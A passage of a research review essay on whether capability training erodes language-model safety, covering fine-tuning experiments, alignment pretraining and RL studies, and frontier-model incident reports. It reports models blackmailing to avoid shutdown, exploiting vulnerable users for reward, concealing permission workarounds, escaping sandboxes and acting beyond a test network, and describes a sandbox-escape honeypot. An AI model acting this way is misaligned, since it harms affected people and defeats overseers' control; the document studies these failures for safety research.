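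With the logit lens, the researchers found that the signal for refusing still grew through the damaged model's later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended up higher. When they replaced the damaged model's last-layer activations with those of the safe model, 96.9% of the preference for refusal returned. This result is only weak evidence about what caused the change, because last-layer activations determine the next word almost directly, so swapping them would carry over the behaviour whatever the cause.

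The recovery experiments are more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Without any further training, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. These results fit the earlier evidence that models can stop refusing while they still recognise harm. *DataShield* (2026) also reports this after benign fine-tuning.

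An older explanation is that safety is lost because particular training examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that did so least. For the Llama version with 256 safety examples, the ASR was 54% or 62%, depending on how they measured this, compared with 83% for a random 100. Choosing examples this way reduced the damage in that version, but most of it remained.

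### Comparing four versions of the model

To separate generic disruption from the effect of a skill, a team needs four versions of the same model:

- the **untouched model**, which gets no further training;
- the **matched control**, which gets the same amount and kind of training without the new skill;
- the **skill-trained model**;
- a **protected model**, which gets the skill training with some safety examples mixed in.

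If R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

skill-linked loss = (R_untouched − R_skill) − (R_untouched − R_control) = R_control − R_skill

The untouched model cancels out of the formula, but the team still needs it to measure the generic disruption, R_untouched − R_control. The protected model shows whether the loss was avoidable, provided it learned the skill equally well.

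In a made-up example, the untouched model refuses 98% of harmful requests, the control 80% and the skill-trained model 70%. The total loss is 28 percentage points, and the skill accounts for 10 of them, or about 36%.

The share changes if the team measures refusal in log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), a common scale for comparing percentages:

| Model | Refusal | Odds of refusing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
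| Untouched | 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
| Matched control | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Skill-trained | 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |

In log-odds, the total loss is 3.04, and the skill accounts for 0.54 of it, or 18%. Log-odds measure the proportional change in the odds of refusal, whereas percentage points measure the change in the share of requests refused. Control training divided the odds of refusal by about 12, and the skill divided them by a further 1.7.

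Percentage points are better for estimating harm. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the three models answer 20, 200 and 300, so the skill led to 100 more harmful answers. Log-odds are more useful for comparing how strongly training weakened refusal in models that started with different refusal rates. The two scales can rank experiments differently. If a skill lowers refusal from 99% to 95% in one model and from 70% to 60% in another, the second model's refusal rate falls more in percentage points (10 against 4), but the first's falls more in log-odds (1.65 against 0.44).

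A study should therefore report every version's raw refusal rate, so that readers can calculate either share. It should also report each version's scores on the new skill and on general knowledge, and the number of requests. With 200 requests per model, the 95% interval for the 10-point loss linked to the skill runs from about 2 to 18 points, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The control training must also leave the model refusing often enough for a further drop to show. Guo and colleagues' training left one model refusing only about 14% of requests. If the control did as much damage, even a skill that was very bad for safety could lower refusal only a little further.

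### What the control has to match

A good control model trains with the same settings as the skill-trained model and on the same number of examples, with answers of similar length and format. Its training also has to change the weights by a similar amount, which the copying exercise used as a control for maths training may not have done. The experiments on emergent misalignment compare training on secure code with training on insecure code, which keeps the amount of training fixed but varies whether the examples are harmful.

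*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that comes fairly close to separating these two causes, though it was not designed to. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned copies of it on different harmless tasks with identical settings. The attack success rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on 5,000 school maths problems and 6.2% after fine-tuning on 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Both copies were trained on the same number of examples, so that number cannot explain the 60-point gap.

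Learning maths may not explain the whole gap. Film-review labels are about one word long, while maths solutions take several sentences, so the maths data contained far more text to learn from and looked more like ordinary replies. Sorting reviews is also a skill, though a simpler one. A better control might use worked solutions of the same length to problems the model can already solve.

A scaffold avoids generic disruption because it involves no further training. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave five agents written instructions for carrying out tasks, which another model repeatedly revised using feedback from harmless tasks alone. The agents got better at harmless tasks, but they also committed more safety violations when given harmful requests. Like the model that learned Tarn, they may have been willing to carry out such requests all along.

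### Learning rate

The learning rate is the step size α in the earlier formula for a single training step. Two runs can teach a skill equally well but damage safety by very different amounts because one used a higher learning rate.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) showed this most clearly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per update), then tested it on five other abilities, two of them measured by safety benchmarks.

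| Training settings | Gain on MMLU | Average change in the other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 128 | +9.3 points | −33.0 points |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | +12.1 points | +0.6 points |

The model learned more with the gentler settings, and its old abilities did not decline on average. Learning new material would have seemed to conflict severely with keeping old abilities in a comparison that used only the first row.

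Safety scores also held up fairly well under gentle training when the gain in skill was large. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills and chose the settings with the best combined score for learning and retention:

| Skill | Score on the skill, before → after | Refusal benchmark, before → after | Jailbreak benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 33.9% → 68.6% | 77.2% → 75.1% | 21.5% → 18.0% |
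| Using tools | 41.2% → 69.8% | 77.2% → 73.8% | 21.5% → 17.6% |
| US bar exam questions | 49.7% → 73.0% | 77.2% → 65.2% | 21.5% → 10.7% |

The chemistry score doubled while the refusal score fell by two points. This is some of the best evidence that a model can become much more skilled without refusing much less, although Qwen was weak against jailbreaks from the start, so its resistance to them had little room to fall. Training for the bar exam reduced safety more, even with the best settings. Without a matched control, we can't tell whether legal knowledge contributed to the drop.

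A high learning rate can also remove behaviour that the training data never contradict. In one set of experiments posted online, a model with 235 billion weights at first mentioned elephants when a prompt contained the flag 0 and cats when it contained the flag 1. The researchers then trained it only on prompts with the flag 0, so the data never contradicted the rule about cats. At a high learning rate, the model came to mention elephants whatever the flag. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, habits like this often survived, even when the model trained for at least six times as many updates as were needed to make up for the lower rate.

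Refusal is in a similar position during skill training, because maths problems neither contradict it nor exercise it. The result also means that a team cannot make up for a different learning rate by changing the length of training. The control and the skill-trained model need the same rate, and the team should repeat the whole comparison at several rates. If the loss of safety linked to the skill appears only at the highest rate, the training recipe is a more likely cause than the skill.

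### More checks on the cause

If the new skill causes the loss of safety, refusal should keep falling as the skill grows. Measuring both at many checkpoints tests this. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found instead that harmful answers generally rose in the first pass or two through the data and then declined, while skill kept improving. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models for five passes. At its most accurate checkpoint, Qwen3-8B had improved from 44.4% to 76.8% on school maths, while its rate of harmful answers had risen only from 6.8% to 7.0%. The researchers do not know why safety recovers. In the four models tested in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness stayed high or kept rising, so the recovery may depend on the data or settings.

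Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that such curves can overstate the loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The apparent rate of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B rose to 35.8%. Researchers can catch this error by measuring whether the replies are coherent or by reading some of them.

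A steady cause can also produce a sudden effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. To find a dangerous direction in the space of weights, the researchers trained a copy on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights. They then measured

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · v̂

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θₜ for the weights at step t, and v̂ for the dangerous direction scaled to length 1. Early in training, p rose quickly to about 6, yet the model's safety score slipped only from 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, but the score collapsed to below 1. A collapse in refusal could therefore coincide with a sudden gain in skill simply because accumulated drift crossed a threshold at that point. A matched control that drifts as far without the skill would expose the coincidence.

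Skill training might reduce safety only because it changes the model more than the control training does. Comparing how far each model's weights moved, ‖θ − θ₀‖, helps to rule this out, and a control that moved only a tenth as far is a poor one. But models whose weights moved equally far may not be equally disrupted. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of distance and found that none differed noticeably between runs that caused severe forgetting and runs that did not.

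There is also a mathematical reason for caution. In an undated paper, *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's answers to other inputs:

spillover ≥ c × (γ × ‖r₀‖ / (α × σ))²

Here r₀ is the model's initial error on the new examples, σ is the greatest sensitivity of its answers on those examples to a change in the weights, and γ measures how strongly the weight changes needed for the new examples also affect other inputs. Both c and the scaling factor α are constants. If γ is well above zero, fitting the new examples must change other answers, however little the weights move. The proof covers squared-error training under smoothness conditions, its implications weaken as the number of examples grows, and the experiments used only simple models. The result still supports comparing the directions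 of weight changes as well as their sizes.

Repeating each run with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, makes the results less dependent on chance. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a one-billion-weight Llama had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82 after training on the same data, depending only on the seed. That difference is almost as large as the skill-linked loss in the invented example. With a single run of each version, chance could easily produce a loss of that size or hide one.

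Finally, a recovery test can show whether learning the skill damaged safety in a different way than generic training does. The team would give the control and the skill-trained model the same ten safety examples and measure how much refusal returned. If both recovered fully, the extra loss from the skill would look like more of the disruption that generic training causes. If only the control recovered, the skill probably changed something that generic training leaves alone. Like the relearning test for erased refusals, this test needs a model that never had safety training for comparison. It also needs harmless requests, to detect a model that seems to have recovered only because it refuses everything.

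### Safety loss as forgetting

Researchers have long known that neural networks trained on a new task can lose old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treat refusal as the old task and the new skill as the next one, which lets them borrow methods that others developed to prevent forgetting. The best of these, dark experience replay, keeps a small store of safety examples along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. While the model learns the new task, it also minimizes

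task error + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where z is the stored set of scores for a harmful request x, f(x) is the current model's scores for the same request, and λ sets the importance of staying close. The stored examples amounted to 5% of the task data. After maths training, the ASR was 0.5% instead of 66.0%, and accuracy on maths was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. A method that only penalized changes to weights important for safety did much worse, leaving the ASR at 44.8%.

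Replay's success suggests that most of the safety loss in this experiment was avoidable and that the maths skill did not depend on that loss. But the comparison cannot show that all of the loss came from further training in general, because replay would also counteract damage from the skill itself.

Mixing in safety data does not always help. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. For Llama-3-8B, the average ASR was 20.2% after task training alone. Adding random examples from the Aegis safety dataset lowered it to 7.5%, but adding random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Their method, which picks the examples where the model's current reply is furthest from a refusal, lowered ASR to 4.3% with Aegis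 and 13.7% with BeaverTails. When a model trained with safety data does badly, the cause may therefore be the safety data more than the new skill. Adding more safety data also generally made the models refuse more harmless requests.

Further training can make a model forget more than how to refuse. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical data, and compared many of their abilities and habits before and after. One 80-billion-weight Qwen model looked stable on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. The study found that forgetting was not tied to training on a specialist subject, which fits generic disruption better than damage from a particular skill. Models also forgot less after preference tuning than after training on example answers, so the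 control should use the same training method as well as the same amount of data.

### Avoidable losses still happen

The loss of safety may seem to matter little for the sharp left turn if gentle training settings and a few safety examples prevent most of it. Much of this evidence fits Pope's forecast of problems that ordinary engineering can fix.

But people have to look for the damage before they can repair it, and the usual practice of choosing a training recipe by its accuracy on the new task hides the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold generally improved that accuracy but also greatly increased the loss of safety across all three models and most tasks. Someone who wanted the best accuracy would choose the less safe model without noticing. In the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, choosing the settings by chemistry score alone added 2.2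 points of skill and 7.1 points of forgetting. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness climbs to a plateau once the learning rate passes 0.00005, the rate Guo and colleagues used in their 100-example experiments.

Training a model to be more capable can therefore reduce its safety even when the new ability itself does not. A developer who wants to know whether the next version of a model will be safe needs the total loss, which was 28 points in the invented example. Someone who wants to know whether becoming more capable undermines alignment needs the loss that remains after subtracting the control's, which was 10 points. No published study seems to have measured this remaining loss for a large, abrupt gain in ability.

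## Does alignment put in before capability training last through it?

Most of the experiments so far took a finished, safety-trained model and added a skill. But frontier developers often build many of a model's skills late in training, with heavy RL on maths, code and agent tasks. Any good disposition the model picked up earlier has to survive that training.

Saving safety training for the very end could avoid the problem, but that training can cover only some of the situations a newly capable model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar agent tasks the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave,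 probably in part from science fiction. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

A model might also pick up an unwanted goal early in post-training, then fake good behaviour to protect it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model is less likely to do this if it starts post-training close to the intended values. They tested whether pretraining can move a model closer to those values, but they did not test the suggestion itself.

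### Good examples in the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with almost all discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

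The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or secretly to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
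|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The textbook questions are only a mild test of generalization, though, because the same AI model wrote both sets in the same format.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by preference tuning, with some safety data in both. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can target a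 bad behaviour more easily once the model has learned to represent it.

The documents also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of the base model's training. The finished model then gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the team included the documents throughout.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the effect survived further harmless training on about 1.9 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python coding. All the models stayed close to where post-training had left them. An early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* had reported that models slid back towards the tendencies they had learned before post-training. The team withdrew that claim after repeating the test with much more data, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The extra training may not have made the models much more capable, since they had already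 seen the multiple-choice questions.

But the good documents gave no consistent protection against harmful training. When the team fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned.

### The same documents before reasoning RL

The post-training in that study included no RL, which is the stage that matters most for a capability jump. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Tomek Korbak et al., March 2026) tested the same documents on a much stronger model that then went through reasoning RL.

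The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, they trained one version on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (roughly 340 million word fragments), a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on none. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RL on maths, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. The finished versions did about equally well on hard science questions and competitive programming, at the level OpenAI expected for their size.

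The researchers then ran tests increasingly unlike the documents. On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The next seven tests used chat. They included real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw out deception, a check on compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Whether the documents showed good or bad AIs made little difference on five of them. Good examples led to better behaviour in the blackmail scenario, but bad examples led to better scores on a benchmark of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. Both versions did at least as well on every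 chat test as the version trained without the documents. Training on any documents about AI alignment may have mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved.

In the last tests, the models worked as agents. Some tests gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Each version did best on some of the tests, and their averages did not differ significantly.

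Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL, although nothing in the training rewarded safe behaviour. On the two-choice questions, scores for the version with good examples and the version without documents stayed flat or fell slightly. Outside what the documents covered, RL had a larger effect than midtraining. The difference midtraining had planted between the versions mostly faded, but on the chat tests this was not because capability training had made the models behave worse.

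The result fits Pope's forecast better than it fits a sharp left turn, though Soares would not count it against his view. The experiment is a limited test of trained safety, and of refusal in particular, because the models had no safety training to lose and were not tested on a standard list of harmful requests. A model that reasons better may also be better at noticing a test or working out which answer a grader wants. OpenAI lists awareness of testing among the things future work should control for.

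### Why the results differ

Both teams found an effect in the same direction on the two-choice questions, the only tests they both ran. Their results differ in how large the effect is and how far it extends.

Reasoning RL probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI found that training on documents about badly behaved AIs did harm on questions close to those documents, but the harm tended to disappear during reasoning training. Tice and colleagues had no comparable stage. They also ran no chat or agent tests like OpenAI's, because their models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, so their effect might also have faded on tests less similar to the documents. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering and scored much higher from the start, which left less room for the documents to help.

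The amount of text is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used 340 million word fragments, far fewer than the 5.5 billion in the main pretraining experiment, and suggests that this may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues got nearly as good a result by adding only about 500 million late in training. A larger model might need more.

The content of the documents may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have, and fictional stories in which AIs act on those values and the narration explains why. Together, these cut the rate of blackmail in the engineer scenario from 65% to 19%.

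The researchers then prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had read the constitution documents, and trained them all with RL. The advantage of the documents lasted, and the models kept improving. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because this RL used tasks that targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model learning to cheat in RL tasks that encourage cheating. A little contrary training can be enough to undo earlier training, as when a model mostly abandoned the fictional shipping charter after a few training examples favoured profit.

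Documents may also work by changing what a model learns from later safety training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had models read about a written specification of their intended behaviour before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification they had read about. Early documents could therefore be valuable even if their direct effect fades, as long as safety training follows. OpenAI's experiment included no safety training, so it could not have detected this benefit.

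Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the company's tests. That does not rule out other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure among frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

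### Rewarding good behaviour during RL

Developers can also keep reinforcing a disposition while a model's skills grow, much as the 50-example repair mixed safety examples into reasoning training. Another OpenAI team did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* and found no loss of ability in science, maths or coding.

The team replaced 5% of the data in an RL run with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps. The conversations covered 12 fields. In one conversation, the model had to plan a risky firmware update in stages. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary RL data alone.

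The model with the new data beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour that other teams built for other purposes, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. When the team trained on the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, the gains disappeared, so the reward, not the subject matter, was responsible. A version whose beneficial conversations were all about health still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

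Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But it did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only requests that neither model refused.

The team first tested whether instructions could override the disposition. When they told the models to act as careless medical advisers, the baseline's score on a set of health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 (higher is better), while the score of the model with beneficial training fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to instructions to act as a careful adviser, so the beneficial training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

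The team then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

| Test | Fall, model before any RL | Fall, model after RL with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional, clinicians' questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
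| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour in the model with beneficial training. The comparison model had been through no RL, though, and the team acknowledges that heavy RL of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. Using the matched baseline from the earlier tests would have settled whether this explained the difference.

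More importantly for capability jumps, these tests measure whether alignment survives harmful training, not whether it survives a gain in skill. Training on bad medical advice directly contradicts the aligned disposition, while skill training usually doesn't, so resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the effect of good documents survived harmless training but didn't protect against bad advice. A direct test would continue the OpenAI model's RL without the 5% of beneficial data and check whether its advantage faded as its skills improved.

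### When RL rewards the harmful answer

RL that trains skills may reward bad behaviour by accident, as it did when Shen's agents earned more by breaking a usage limit. Safety training can offer some protection, because in most RL a model learns only from its own answers. If safety training has made harmful answers very rare, RL has few of them to reinforce.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, call this protection a safety buffer. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, to please simulated users. Half of the users rewarded the model for endorsing what they already wanted, even if it would hurt them. When one user, an aspiring fashion model, asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, a Llama model replied, "you'd be a fool not to try".

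Another model rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers calculated

gap = harm to users who reward bad advice − harm to other users

A large gap means the model has learned to single out people it can exploit. Larger models had smaller gaps when they played a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and gap), but larger gaps when they gave advice as a general assistant (0.81) and on political questions (0.72).

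The researchers then made the general-advice setting more like the therapy setting. They told the model that it was a therapist, stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. The correlation moved most of the way towards the therapy result. Larger models seem to be better at acting on explicit signs that someone needs care, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

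Eshuijs and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training only in the therapy setting, where they also trained two base models with seven billion weights. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little or no harm. So the buffer there came from safety training, not size. The effect of model size reversed in the other two settings, but this doesn't show that safety training made things worse there. Nobody yet knows how much it helps in those settings.

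The buffer can also fail suddenly. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, showed no gap at the start. The smallest behaved well for the first half of training, then rapidly became more exploitative than much smaller models. Tests before training did not predict which models would fail, and neither did most standard safety benchmarks.

These runs used only 600 training examples each and taught the models to please people, which is not much of a new skill. They still suggest how a capability jump could weaken this kind of protection. A more capable model might produce harmful but profitable strategies that it could not have thought of before, which RL could then reinforce. The protection also depends on the model learning from its own answers. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning bypasses it, which fits Cho and colleagues' finding that copying worked solutions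 weakened refusal far more than RL did.

### Training a model to recover

Safety training often changes only the first few words of a reply, so a model that has started on a harmful answer tends to continue it. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) introduces PEARL, a method meant to make safe behaviour more durable by having models practise recovering from a bad start. PEARL collects bad answers from a misbehaving model and cuts them off at random points. During RL, the model being trained sometimes continues one of these fragments and sometimes answers from scratch, and it is rewarded for finishing well.

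Researchers tested this by teaching a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then using several methods to train it not to. They next fine-tuned each resulting model on 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to the hints. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, the rate of cheating rose after this fine-tuning from 6.0% to 11.5% when the earlier training against cheating was supervised, from 6.3% to 12.7% when it used ordinary RL, and from 1.7% to 3.8% when it used PEARL.

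PEARL had the lowest cheating rate throughout, but the rate roughly doubled after reasoning training for all three repairs. PEARL's advantage after that training therefore came mainly from having removed more of the habit beforehand. The reasoning examples did not produce a capability jump, since accuracy on the multiple-choice questions without hints fell slightly in all three cases.

PEARL did hold up better than supervised repair, though not in every case, when the team retrained models on their original bad behaviour. One GPT-OSS model had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After a supervised repair, 6,000 more examples of such code brought its misaligned answers back up to 17.4%. After PEARL, they stayed close to zero even with 18,000 examples. But in a smaller Qwen model with the cheating habit, the supervised repair held up better than PEARL against larger amounts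 of retraining.

Studies of durable safety use the word "durable" for resistance to very different things:

| Method | Later training in the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AIs (Tice and colleagues) | Preference tuning, then harmless quizzes and coding | Mostly held |
| The same | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Failed |
| The same documents (OpenAI) | RL on maths, code and reasoning | Held only on questions like the documents |
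| Constitution documents and stories (Kutasov and colleagues) | RL that targeted harmlessness | Held, and behaviour improved |
| Rewards for beneficial traits during RL | Bad medical advice | Fell less than in a model without RL |
| PEARL (He and colleagues) | Reasoning examples, or the original bad behaviour | Usually the lowest rate of bad behaviour |
| Safety pretraining passed on by a teacher (Shang and colleagues) | School maths | Mostly held in the small model |
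| Replaying stored safety examples (Alssum and colleagues) | School maths | Held |

Only OpenAI's midtraining experiment combined an early disposition with a large gain in reasoning, and the disposition had little effect outside the domain where it was trained. Replay did very well, but it works by continuing to train the model on safety examples while it learns new skills. That suits skills a developer teaches on purpose. It would help less with an ability that appears unexpectedly, since nobody would have written safety examples for it.

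Durability is also desirable only if the disposition it preserves is good. The team that trained models on beneficial traits notes that models can have harmful personas too, and says developers should study how to keep those from becoming locked in. Soares's worry about a system that protects its own goals is likewise a worry that a disposition will last when it shouldn't.

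## What happened to alignment when frontier models really jumped?

OpenAI built research models for its midtraining experiment. Real releases allow a comparison on a larger scale, because developers usually publish a much more capable model's safety results next to those of earlier models. The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

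### How big the jump was

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and comparing each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

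Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, so the increase may have come from more searching.

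The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major model releases, is more sceptical, arguing in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend once you allow for its size and the time since earlier models. The gain was large and covered many skills, but it was much less sudden than the breakthrough on the Manufactoria puzzles.

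### Better behaved and more dangerous

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, concludes that it was the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained "by essentially all available measures". *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, lists some of the gains. The rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads had succeeded about 20% of the time, and now almost never did.

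Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". In a separate risk report, it explained that Mythos Preview was more capable, that people used it with less supervision, and that its skill at software and hacking made it better at working around restrictions. A model that takes destructive actions a thirtieth as often still does more total harm if each one does more than thirty times the damage, or if it gets more than thirty times as many chances.

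The failures generally involved reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task that a user had set, according to a passage of the card quoted in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to hide what they had done. In one of the card's case studies, a model covered up a workaround for a permission limit, and in another, a model covered up that it had accessed the correct answer.

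Soares predicted a different failure, in which a system becomes deceptive to pursue goals its makers never intended. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview had no significant coherent goals of that sort, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Its failures look more like those of Shen's agents, which broke a usage limit because doing so got more work done. Both put the task ahead of the restraints on them.

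### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026 with modestly stronger hacking skills than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of the simulated attacks in one benchmark, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged its alignment slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8's, and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

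In an outside test, AISI then asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the simulation and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

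Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach.

Anthropic tests for this last behaviour with Siren. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that it gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside it that would help with the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), describes the design in more detail. There are 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress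 urgency or call for a search, but they never ask or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first, and the models run without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

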